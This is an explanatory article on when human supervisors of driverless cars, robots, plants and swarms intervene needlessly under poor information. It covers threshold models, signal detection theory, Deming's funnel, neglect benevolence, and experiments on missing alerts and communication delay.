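# Needless human intervention in supervised autonomous systems when information is poor

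## What does a supervisor of an autonomous system do, and when is an intervention needless?

A supervisor of an autonomous system is a person who watches a machine that runs itself and who can redirect it, take it over or stop it. The machine may be a robot, a driverless vehicle, a chemical plant or a software agent. The supervisor mainly decides when to step in, often with information that is late, unreliable or missing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have examined this decision since the 1970s. Much of their work concerns supervisors who do too little, but supervisors with poor information may also step in too often and interrupt machines that would have managed alone.

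A monitor in a control room sees on a screen that a driverless car has stood still for 40 seconds. The car may be stuck, or it may be letting out a passenger whom the forward camera cannot show. The monitor can send for help or wait. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) put 24 people in roughly this position. They watched video from simulated fleets of three to nine cars and called a separate operator for any car that seemed to need one. Of the calls for cars that needed no help, 53.7% came while a passenger was getting in or out, and those stops lasted 45 seconds on average. One participant explained that the longer they went without news, the less sure they were that the stop was deliberate.

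### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare the supervisor to a manager, who gives general directives and gets summaries back from staff who handle the details. Under their strict definition, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop itself, meaning that it senses the results of its own actions and corrects for them without waiting for the person. A driverless car meets this definition. Their broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for display or expand an operator's commands into detailed actions.

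In their account, the supervisor repeats five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene and learn. Monitoring includes making small changes to settings while automatic control continues. Intervening means interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand or make repairs. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. A wider definition is more useful for comparing cars with power plants and software, so here an intervention is any act by the supervisor that changes what the system would otherwise have done.

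Interventions vary widely in depth. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while small children walk past, take the controls and park by hand, or change a setting so that the car turns back sooner when it nears a tree. In each case the automation resumes afterwards. Herrmann argues that intervention should remain an exception, because a system that needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced.

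A supervisor who must approve each action has a different job from one who watches and may step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A system that needs approval does not act, while one that is only watched continues along what the paper calls its default path. One supervisor can hold both roles, as with a car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own route unless somebody overrides it. The idea of a needless intervention fits the watching role, since only there does the system continue its task when left alone. The equivalent in the approving role is a needless refusal.

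The best-known way of ranking such arrangements is a ten-point scale of levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Baum and Laux point out that the step from 5 to 6 changes the person's role in kind, from approving to watching, although it looks like one more increment. Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) makes an older objection that bears more directly on needless intervention, which is that the scale does not cover how a supervisor should decide when to step in or when to back off again.

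Not all robotaxi fleets today employ monitors like the one in the example. The robotaxi company Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote agents do not watch cars continuously. They answer questions that a car sends, and the car may reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) does not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation at all, because a person can monitor effectively only with a defined objective, knowing what to detect or react to. "Call someone if the car is stuck" is a loosely defined objective. Nobody outside the companies knows how often their staff step in; all seven firms that the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) refused to say.

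### Four outcomes

Whether the monitor should have called for help depends on what the car would have done without help. There are four cases, depending on how the car would have behaved and whether the monitor called.

| | Left alone, the car would have stayed stuck | Left alone, the car would have driven on |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor steps in** | Needed intervention: an operator frees the car | Needless intervention: an operator takes over a car that was letting out a passenger |
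| **The monitor waits** | Missed intervention: the car blocks the road | Correct restraint: the passenger gets out and the car leaves |

An intervention is needless if the outcome is no better than it would have been had the supervisor left the system alone. The outcome includes the operator's time and any delay to traffic. A missed intervention is a failure to step in when doing so would have improved the outcome. In the Motor1 story *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman sat behind two stationary Waymo cars for 50 minutes before she called the police. This looks like a missed intervention, provided that somebody at the company could have moved the cars sooner.

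We can observe what happens with an intervention or without it, but never both. If the monitor sends an operator after 40 seconds, nobody learns whether the car would have left on its own at 45. Dekker and Woods argued that this makes it hard to learn on the job, because early interventions resolve problems that may never have developed and so remove the evidence of whether they were needed. Researchers have to find the missing outcome another way. Bogg and Birrell staged the stops themselves, so they knew beforehand which ones required help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared the area a robot covered under novice, intermediate and experienced supervisors with the area it covered unsupervised. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* recommends that any such evaluation compare the combined team with both the person alone and the automation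 alone, and reports that the team usually performs between the two. If a team does worse than its automation alone, the human contributions have lowered its performance overall, but the average does not show which ones were responsible.

Comparing *Y*₁ with *Y*₀ needs some care, because an intervention can go wrong even when someone needed to step in. A premature intervention is one that would have worked better later. Suppose a road closure has trapped the car. An operator who picks a detour at 40 seconds, before knowing which streets are shut, may have to pick again, while one who acts at 90 seconds gets it right. The car needed help in both cases. Bogg and Birrell write of a compulsion to intervene "unnecessarily or prematurely" and give the example of a car that waits at a green light for a queue the monitor can't see. If the queue clears by itself, the intervention was needless rather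 than premature.

An intervention can also take more control than the problem requires, as when an operator steers the car by hand although a short instruction would have been enough. Dekker and Woods treat timing, breadth (how many vehicles the supervisor takes control of) and depth (how much authority the supervisor takes from each) as separate judgements that constrain one another.

A supervisor can also carry out a needed intervention badly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes a case from January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past, without crashing, while the bus's stop arms were still out. Staying put would have been better,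 so on that comparison alone the intervention was needless. But the agent was responding to a query, and the fault lay in the answer, so telling agents to hold back more would be an odd remedy.

Field data will often mix the error of stepping in needlessly with the error of correcting badly. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, found that people step in when a robot's progress seems slow to them, and that the corrections they then make are suboptimal. A bad result after such a correction could come from the decision to step in or from the correction itself.

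### A needless intervention can still be reasonable

The monitor has to decide whether to call before knowing the outcome. Suppose the monitor knows only that a car has stood for 40 seconds, and one in five such cars is stuck. Suppose also that a call takes one unit of effort and leaving a stuck car is ten times as bad. Calling about a hundred such cars takes 100 units of effort. Leaving all hundred is as bad as spending 200 units, because twenty of them are stuck. The monitor should therefore call every time, even though eighty of the hundred calls will be needless.

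Now suppose only one car in fifty is stuck. Calling every time still costs 100, but leaving the cars alone costs 20, so a monitor who always calls is making a systematic mistake. Any single call looks the same in both situations. One needless intervention, even a striking one, therefore cannot show that a supervisor has intervention bias, a systematic tendency to step in more often or earlier than the evidence and the costs justify. Showing that requires many cases, including those in which the supervisor waited, and some estimate of how often the system fails and what each error costs.

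By that standard, the 53.7% from the Coventry simulation is limited evidence. It is a share of the needless calls, so it shows where they cluster but not what proportion of passenger stops drew a call. The experiment also did not measure how much harm a blocked road or a needless call causes.

### How information degrades

"Poor information" covers at least four conditions, and they need not affect a supervisor in the same way.

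A supervisor can lack information. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), on an interface for remote operators, describes how hard it is for someone outside the car to gauge acceleration, speed, the slope of the road and the feel of the pedals. Participants in the Coventry simulation could not see the passengers.

The information that reaches a remote supervisor can be delayed. Companies told Markey's office that their average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility put its worst case at 500. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance, where the person advises and the car does the driving. Half a second hardly matters to a monitor wondering about a stop that has already lasted 40 seconds, though it matters a great deal to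 someone who is steering.

Information can be noisy, meaning that the signal arrives but is unreliable. Herrmann's example is software that uses fluctuations in pressure to predict when industrial pumps will fail. Such systems often raise false alarms when they are new, and a plant that acted on every alarm would pay for many unnecessary repairs.

Finally, information can be accurate and prompt without showing what the system intends to do. The monitor may know exactly where the car is and that it has stopped, but not whether it plans to move. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's simulated air traffic incident faced both this problem and missing data, because an aircraft's radio had failed and they could only guess its altitude and destination. Participants in the Coventry simulation who wanted better information suggested video from inside the car or more update messages. Video would supply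 missing data but not the car's intention, which a message could provide.

### Anomalies and exceptions

A car that stands still for 40 seconds is at most what Dekker and Woods would call an anomaly, meaning behaviour of the underlying process that departs from a standard or from what people expect. An exception, in their terms, is a judgement about how well others are handling the situation or will handle it. In air traffic, two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, and an exception arises when the controller has reason to doubt that the pilots will resolve the conflict.

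The difference matters because an autonomous system exists to deal with anomalies. If the car has stopped for a passenger, or for a blocked lane that it is about to steer around, that is an anomaly but not an exception, and intervening will gain nothing. Alarms tend to track anomalies, since a computer can measure a stationary car or a shrinking gap far more easily than whether somebody is coping. The participant who came to doubt that a stop was deliberate went from seeing an anomaly to suspecting an exception, and the only new evidence was that time had passed. The passing of time is some evidence, since stuck cars stay put for longer, but how strong it is depends on how long ordinary passenger stops last.

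Uncertainty about how well the machine is handling a problem can also discourage supervisors from intervening. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic controls were doing. They were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic compensation, so they often let anomalies escalate.

### Neighbouring terms

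Several established terms are close in meaning to intervention bias. One is disuse of automation, which means relying on it too little, as when a company keeps human drivers on a route that driverless cars would serve better. Disuse can occur before there is anything to supervise. Intervention bias can occur with little or no disuse, as when a monitor is content to let the cars drive but calls for help at every long passenger stop.

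Action bias is a preference for acting even when doing nothing has the better expected result. It is one of several possible explanations for intervention bias. A supervisor without action bias could still step in too often, for example because they overestimate how often cars get stuck.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does despite contrary evidence. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues divides the resulting errors into omissions, where people miss a problem because the automation did not detect it, and commissions, where they wrongly follow its instructions. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces this definition in a discussion of hiring software. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not name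 an opposite tendency.

Automation bias can cause missed interventions through omission errors and needless ones through commission errors, so it is not simply the reverse of intervention bias. In the Coventry simulation, participants sent help 92% of the time when a car signalled for it and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Monitors who follow a car's messages that closely will also step in when a message is a false alarm. Such a needless intervention is a case of automation bias if the video on their screen plainly contradicts the message.

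## When should a supervisor with poor information step in?

No supervisor can be right every time, but over many similar cases some ways of deciding do less harm than others. The least harmful way is the standard for judging whether a supervisor has intervention bias. It depends on how likely failure is, how much harm each kind of error does, how good the evidence is, and whether better evidence will arrive in time.

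### The intervention threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system will fail if the supervisor leaves it alone. A needless intervention costs *c*, which covers the operator's time and any disruption. A needed intervention avoids a loss of *B*, after subtracting what the intervention itself costs. Over many cases, stepping in gains *B* in a share *p* of them and loses *c* in the rest, so it has the better expected result when

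pB > (1 − p)c

Solving for *p* gives the intervention threshold, the probability of failure above which the supervisor should step in:

p∗ = c / (c + B)

In the example of the stationary cars, a call took one unit of effort and leaving a stuck car was ten times as bad. So *c* is 1, *B* is 10 − 1 = 9, and the threshold is 10%. A rate of one stuck car in five is above the threshold, and a rate of one in fifty is below it.

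Medical researchers call this the threshold model. Pauker and Kassirer developed it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy person. This is the same expression with *H* in place of *c*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

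It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula, because *B* depends on how well the intervention works as well as on how bad the failure is. If an operator can free only half of the stuck cars, a call that costs 1 avoids an average loss of 5 instead of 10, and the threshold doubles to 20%. Poor information can have this effect, since an operator who can't see which streets are shut will pick worse detours. Missing video may therefore be a reason to wait, even though it makes a supervisor uneasy about waiting.

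People using the model can also count the same uncertainty twice, an error that Djulbegovic and colleagues find in its medical uses. Suppose a worn pump has a 20% chance of breaking, a breakdown costs 100, and stopping the pump costs 10. Leaving it running costs 20 on average, so the supervisor should stop it. Someone who enters that average of 20 as the loss from a breakdown and multiplies it by 20% again will get 4 and leave the pump running. An evaluator who makes this mistake will see intervention bias in a supervisor who was right to stop the pump.

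People may also disagree about the costs. Doctors often treat at probabilities where the threshold model would not recommend treatment, and one explanation Djulbegovic and colleagues offer is that patients and doctors do not weigh benefits and harms equally. If a supervisor steps in at a 5% chance of failure, we cannot tell from watching whether they overestimate that chance or think a missed failure is so serious that *B* is 19 times *c*.

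### From evidence to a decision

Supervisors have to judge, without seeing the probabilities, whether a car on a screen or a needle on a gauge looks more like trouble than like normal running. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such judgements. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) expresses it in terms of expected value, using the base rate of the thing to be detected, the payoffs of right and wrong answers, and how much the evidence when the thing is present overlaps with the evidence when it is absent. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

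Suppose the supervisor reduces everything on the screen to one number, *x*, which is higher when the situation looks more like a failure. For the monitor of driverless cars, *x* might mostly reflect how long a car has stood still. When the system is healthy, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is failing, the curve has the same spread but a higher average, *d′*. The distance *d′* between the two averages is the supervisor's sensitivity. At *d′* = 2 the two curves share about a third of their area, and at *d′* = 0.5 they share about 80%. At *d′* = 0 they coincide, so *x* can't help the supervisor tell a failing system from a healthy one.

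The supervisor steps in whenever *x* is above some cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more failures but produces more needless interventions. Changing the cut-off cannot reduce both missed failures and needless interventions. That requires a higher *d′*.

The best cut-off is the value of *x* at which the probability of failure equals the threshold. With these bell curves, a given *x* is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a failing system as from a healthy one. Multiplying that ratio by the odds of failure before looking, p/(1 − p), gives the odds after looking. The intervention threshold, written as odds, is c/B. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

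x∗ = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (c/B)

The term *d′*/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. If failures are rare or needless interventions are very harmful, β is above 1 and the cut-off moves above the midpoint, so the supervisor should step in less readily. If missed failures are harmful enough, β falls below 1 and the cut-off moves below the midpoint. Because ln(β) is divided by *d′*, the base rate and the harm from errors shift the cut-off most when the evidence is weak.

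### What happens as the evidence gets worse

The table shows what an ideal supervisor would do at three levels of sensitivity when a system fails in 5% of cases. The benefit of a needed intervention is first set at 10 times the harm of a needless one, then at 30 times.

| *B* / *c* | Sensitivity *d′* | Best cut-off | Share of all cases in which to step in | Share of failures caught | Share of interventions that are needless |
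|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.32 | 13% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.14 | 14% | 44% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 7% | 15% | 89% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.77 | 25% | 89% | 82% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.04 | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 30 | 0.5 | −0.66 | 75% | 88% | 94% |

As information gets worse, the best rate of intervention rises slightly and then falls to about half its original value when *B* is 10 times *c*, but triples when *B* is 30 times *c*. The results differ because the base rate of 5% lies between the two thresholds, which are 1/11 (9.1%) in the upper half of the table and 1/31 (3.2%) in the lower half. A supervisor with no evidence has only the base rate to go on, and so should never step in where the threshold is 9.1% and always step in where it is 3.2%. Degraded information pushes an ideal supervisor towards whichever of these two policies is better given the base rate and threshold.

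A supervisor who intervenes more as information gets worse is not necessarily biased. In the last row, the ideal supervisor steps in three times out of four, and 94% of those interventions prove wrong in hindsight. A rate that rises as information gets worse is evidence of intervention bias only if the ideal supervisor's rate would have risen less, stayed level, or fallen.

Losses may also vary from one failure to the next. Suppose half of all failures would cause a loss of 10*c* and half a loss of 50*c*, and the supervisor can't tell them apart. The supervisor should average the losses, which gives 30*c* and a cut-off of 0.77 at *d′* = 2. Averaging the cut-offs for the two losses instead gives 0.92, which is too high. A few very serious failures should therefore make a supervisor readier to act than the averaged cut-off would suggest. Lynn and colleagues demonstrate this with a commuter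 who chooses between cycling and driving when the rain may be light or heavy.

The ideal supervisor also knows how bad the evidence is, but a real one may not. Suppose *B* is 10 times *c* and the supervisor has learned to step in when a reading passes 1.32, which is the right threshold at *d′* = 2. The sensor then becomes four times as noisy, which lowers *d′* to 0.5. Healthy systems now produce readings above 1.32 quite often, and a supervisor who keeps the old rule will step in 38% of the time, when the best rate is 7%. If *d′* instead drops to 0.5 because failing systems give a weaker signal, with no extra noise, the same supervisor will step in 10% of the time. In this example, noisy information therefore causes more needless intervention than missing information does, and a supervisor with no bias toward acting will still intervene too often if the rule stays the same.

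Researchers can estimate both sensitivity and cut-off from behaviour. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), in which *H* is the share of real signals that the person reports, *F* is the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations. In the Coventry simulation, *H* was 92% and *F* was 6%, if we assume that the cars' requests for help were always correct. These figures give a *d′* of about 3 and a β of about 1.25, which is close to neutral. Whether that was the right β depends on the share of cases that needed help and the ratio of *B* to *c*, which the experiment did not supply. It would be right if 5% of cases needed help and *B* was 15 times *c*, or if half of them did and *B* was slightly smaller than *c*. The estimate also pools 24 people who probably used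 different cut-offs.

Even when the costs are known, a gap between a supervisor's cut-off and the best one is weak evidence of a specific urge to intervene. Lynn and colleagues note that people in signal detection experiments generally do not adapt their cut-off easily to the payoffs. A test for intervention bias should therefore include some conditions where the best policy is to step in often and others where it is to hold back. A supervisor who is slow to adapt will intervene too little in the first and too much in the second, while a biased supervisor will tend to intervene too much in both.

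### When the supervisor can wait for more information

Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the threshold model as a rule for doctors who can get no further diagnostic information. A monitor watching a stationary car can usually get more by waiting, since a car that is letting out a passenger will soon drive off. The monitor therefore has to choose between acting now and deciding a little later.

Suppose a short wait would show for certain whether the system is failing. If it is healthy, waiting saves *c*, the cost of a needless intervention. If it is failing, the supervisor can still step in, but the delay has added a loss, *L*. Acting at once is better only if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

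p > c / (c + L)

This is the earlier formula with *L* in place of *B*. Only the loss caused by the delay counts, and it is often a small fraction of the total. If a minute's wait on a quiet street is half as bad as a call, the monitor should call at once only when the car is at least 67% likely to be stuck. With an ambulance behind the car, the same wait might be six times as bad as a call, and the threshold drops to 14%. If one in five cars is stuck, a monitor who calls about every car is right to do so when the decision has to be made on the spot or an ambulance is waiting, but on the quiet street those calls are premature or needless.

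Waiting seldom settles the question completely, so it helps to know how much partial information is worth. When *B* is 10 times *c* and 5% of systems fail, an ideal supervisor with a *d′* of 0.5 gains only about 0.02*c* per case compared with never intervening. With a *d′* of 2, the gain is about 0.29*c*. A supervisor should therefore be willing to wait for the better evidence if the delay does less than 0.27*c* of harm per case.

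How much waiting improves a supervisor's information depends on why the information is poor. If it is late, waiting helps because it will arrive. If it is noisy, waiting helps because independent errors average out. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of independent readings, so 16 readings raise a *d′* of 0.5 to 2. Further readings add much less when their errors are not independent, as with a miscalibrated sensor. If a camera has a blind spot, watching the same picture for longer does not reveal what is in it. When the supervisor does not know what the machine intends, querying the machine may help more than observing it for another minute.

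In these formulas, *c* and *L* depend mostly on reversibility: *c* is small if an intervention is easy to undo, and *L* is small if the harm done while waiting is easy to repair. If a robot arm is moving towards a person's hand, the supervisor should stop it on slight suspicion, because a pause takes only a few seconds and an injury may be permanent. If a chemical reactor is running slightly warm, the supervisor should keep watching when an emergency shutdown would ruin the batch and the cooling system can still bring the temperature down ten minutes from now.

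When intervening and not intervening are both easy to reverse, the supervisor's choice matters little. The choice is hard when neither is easy to reverse, as when a safety officer must decide whether to destroy a rocket that may be veering towards a town. Comparing reversibility doesn't help the officer, who needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much would be lost.

A situation can also change from one kind to another over time. The reactor no longer justifies waiting once its temperature nears the point where cooling stops working. The supervisor's deadline is earlier than that, because the information on the screen is already old, a person takes time to react, and the command takes time to arrive. Long delays therefore make the next update more valuable but leave less time to wait for it.

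Supervisors can sometimes avoid the choice by taking a reversible holding action, such as pausing the machine. This keeps *c* low and prevents further harm, but it is not always safe. Pausing a car on a level crossing, for example, is more dangerous than letting it keep moving. A pause may also prevent the supervisor from learning whether the machine would have coped.

### Correcting errors that are only noise

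So far, a needless intervention has carried a fixed penalty and left the system as reliable as before. Real interventions can make the system itself perform worse. The most demanding form of human oversight described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), called synergy, has to reduce both the risks of the AI system and the risks that human intervention introduces.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show how corrections can add error. Someone drops marbles through the funnel, aiming at a mark on a table. Even when the funnel is directly above the mark, each marble lands some random distance away. If the person leaves the funnel there, the landing points vary only because of these random errors, which have variance σ².

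Now suppose that the person tries to correct every miss. When a marble lands three centimetres to the right of the mark, the person moves the funnel three centimetres to the left, and so on after each drop. Let fₜ be the position of the funnel on drop *t*, measured from the mark, and eₜ the random error. The marble lands at

yₜ = fₜ + eₜ

and the person then moves the funnel by −yₜ, so that its new position is

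fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − (fₜ + eₜ) = −eₜ

The next marble therefore lands at

yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

Each correction carries the random error from the last drop into the next one, which also has its own random error. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Correcting every miss therefore doubles the variance and makes the typical miss about 41% larger.

Poor information makes constant correction more harmful. If the person's errors in judging where each marble landed have a variance of τ², the total variance becomes 2σ² + τ². When these measurement errors are as large as the random errors, constant correction triples the variance. Smaller corrections do less damage. With accurate measurements, moving the funnel by a fifth of each miss raises the variance only 11% above that of a funnel left alone.

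A plant operator who adjusts a setting after every laboratory sample may be making the process worse. Each adjustment seems reasonable because the sample really was off target. The damage appears only as general unsteadiness, which the operator may take as a reason to adjust more often.

The result assumes a stable process, meaning one whose errors vary around the right value and do not drift. If the funnel is off the mark by a constant distance *b*, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of σ² + b², while correcting every miss still gives 2σ², which is smaller when *b* is larger than σ. A better remedy than either is to watch several drops, work out the average miss and move the funnel once. After ten drops, this leaves an average squared miss only 10% above σ². A supervisor who has seen one bad reading cannot tell a random error from a shift, and gathering more readings before acting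 has little downside if the process is not about to cause harm.

### Commands that work better later

With the funnel, the best number of corrections is zero. In other systems the supervisor has to act, but an early command gives a worse result than a later one. Researchers who study swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate by local rules, call this neglect benevolence. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied it with people who steered simulated swarms. The term plays on neglect tolerance, which Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, explain as how long a system can keep performing well enough without human input. Neglect benevolence means that leaving the system alone for a while improves the result.

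Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014). Sycara, one of those colleagues, later presented a version in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016) that starts from four things: the system's dynamics, including its automatic controllers; a measure of performance, such as the time it takes to reach a goal; one human input; and a set of desired goal states. A state is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state gives worse performance than delaying it. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

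In one of Sycara's examples, a swarm receives a new destination. If the operator sends the command at once, the swarm splits and only four robots reach the goal, but all of them arrive if the operator waits. In another, a swarm has to change formation, and the best time to send the command is 20.6 seconds after the start, while 10.0 seconds is too early.

A system whose state is a single number can show why this happens. Suppose the state is 3 and is decaying towards 0, closing 10% of the remaining gap each second. The supervisor now wants it to settle within 0.05 of 1. A command changes the value the state moves towards, but not the 10% rate.

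If the supervisor gives the command at once, the gap to the new target of 1 starts at 2 and shrinks as 2e^(−0.1t). It reaches 0.05 after 10 × ln(2/0.05) seconds, or about 37 seconds. If the supervisor leaves the system alone, the state continues towards 0 as 3e^(−0.1t) and passes 1.05 after 10 × ln(3/1.05) seconds, or about 10.5 seconds. A command at that moment holds it near 1. Waiting cuts the time by more than two-thirds because the system was already moving towards the new target faster than it would have under the new command.

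This intervention is premature rather than needless, because without any command the state would have gone on to 0. It also means that a supervisor with a 20-second deadline will miss it by acting immediately but can meet it by waiting. Sycara reports the same for swarms, which can meet some deadlines only if the command is delayed.

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to act. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. These systems settle down when left alone, and their rate of change is a fixed weighted sum of their present state and the input. Engineers approximate many machines as systems of this kind, so the result applies widely.

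The theorem is still weaker than it may sound, because the definition requires only one state in which delay helps. It does not establish that delay usually helps, or that it helps by much. In the example, delay helps because the new target lies on the path the state is already taking. If the supervisor wanted the state to settle at 4 or −1 instead, any waiting would waste time.

Waiting too long also slows the result. The state stays within 0.05 of the target for only about one second, then drops below 0.95 and has to climb back. A command that comes after about 16 seconds gives a slower result than one given at the start. If the supervisor sees the state half a second late and the command takes another half second to arrive, a command sent when the screen shows 1.05 arrives as the window closes. To act within the window, the supervisor has to predict the state, which requires a good model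 of the system. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best timing, though the 2014 paper recommends automated aids because people's ability to estimate it is limited. A supervisor who has neither the practice nor the aid, and sees the system only late or in part, cannot tell whether a command is too early or too late.

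## Do operators intervene more when information is missing, late or unclear?

Operators sometimes intervene more when information is missing, late or unclear, and sometimes less. To measure the effect of information, researchers have to change it while keeping the system and the task the same, and few experiments do this. Bogg and Birrell's Coventry simulation of driverless cars comes close. They withheld a cue that their 24 participants had learned to expect.

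### When an expected alert does not appear

Each participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials. One large screen showed video from every car. Each video had a stopwatch counting how long the car had been stationary, a text message giving the reason for the stop, and a coloured border. According to the instructions, green meant that the car was moving, amber that it had stopped but probably only for a while, and red that it might not be able to move again. The border turned amber after a car had been stationary for ten seconds.

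In each trial the researchers altered one car's last stop. The car stood still for much longer than ten seconds, but its border did not change colour. Half of the altered stops were what the researchers called "dilemmas", which were meant to prompt a call for an operator. In a dilemma, the car might request help, stay put after a light turned green, get stuck behind other vehicles at a junction or stop without giving a reason. The other half were distractors, stops of similar length that needed no call. Participants without the alert called more often than those with it, both in dilemmas (*p* = .004) and in distractors (*p* = .002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more cars in trouble. Each *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the alert had no effect.

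Wanted and needless calls rose together, as signal detection theory predicts when people lower their cut-off for calling. The alert could hardly have improved anyone's sensitivity, because the border turned amber after ten seconds whatever the reason for the stop, and the stopwatch already showed the seconds. Without the alert, participants lost reassurance but no information about the car.

An ideal supervisor who understood how the border worked would have called equally often in both conditions. Participants did not, so at least one of their two rates seems to have been wrong, but the experiment can't show which. They may have called too readily when the alert was missing, or the alert may have led them to ignore cars that deserved a call. The second would be automation bias, and the paper describes the alert as potentially harmful during real failures.

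It's also possible that neither rate was wrong. A border that stayed green meant that the car was moving, but the video and the stopwatch showed that it had stopped. A participant could reasonably conclude that the car had failed to detect this, which would be a good reason to help it. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a condition in which participants knew that the amber border was switched off.

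The order of events is another weakness. The altered stops always came last in a car's footage, but the researchers compared them with stops from throughout the trials, so impatience or fatigue could explain some of the extra calls. The last stops of other cars in the same trials, where the alert worked, would have been a better comparison. The measure is also coarse, because each person saw only two altered stops of each kind, so an individual's rate of calling without the alert could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

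The other main finding was a strong correlation between how long a car stood still and how likely participants were to call (*r* = .83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Some of this probably reflects good judgement, because dilemmas lasted 51 seconds on average and distractors 19, so a long stop was more likely to deserve a call. A longer stop also gave participants more time to call. But duration mattered among the distractors too, since those that led to a call lasted 30 seconds on average.

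Passenger stops accounted for over half of the needless calls and averaged 45 seconds, almost as long as a dilemma. Stops at traffic lights and in congestion accounted for 22% and 17% of needless calls and averaged about 21 seconds. The forward camera also showed the least during passenger stops. Either the longer stop or the limited view could explain why people called, and the experiment did not separate the two.

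The pressure on participants to call was not overwhelming. When a car did not request help, they held back 94% of the time, and that figure appears to include dilemmas in which the researchers had hoped they would call. Lack of information also wasn't the only source of needless calls. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the main report on the same 24 people, found that participants tended to micromanage when they had as few as three cars to watch, and handed over cars unnecessarily. With three cars, a person can study each one more closely than with nine.

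### Late information

Delay had the opposite effect in an experiment by Walker and colleagues. They asked 21 people to steer a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a 100-by-100-metre area in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Each person worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture took ten seconds to come back, so a person waited 20 seconds to see a command take effect. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed a prediction of where each robot would be by the time the person could see the result.

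| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to change direction | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Participants gave 36% fewer direction commands when information was late (*p* = .028). Each new direction disturbed the swarm, because the robots misread it slightly and then needed time to settle on a common heading. Fewer commands gave them more time to settle, and the connectivity figures show that the swarm held together better.

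Without a delay, people issued the most commands and also found the most targets, so they were not necessarily intervening too much. A swarm that nobody steers will not search the area, so most of the commands were needed in some form, and the experiment is about how often to steer rather than whether to take over. With a delay, participants were not patient about every command. After setting a direction, they could tell the robots to even out their spacing, and they often did so before they could see the effect of the first command. They waited more than 20 seconds to give the spacing command after only 27% of direction changes, which was not significantly different from their behaviour without a delay.

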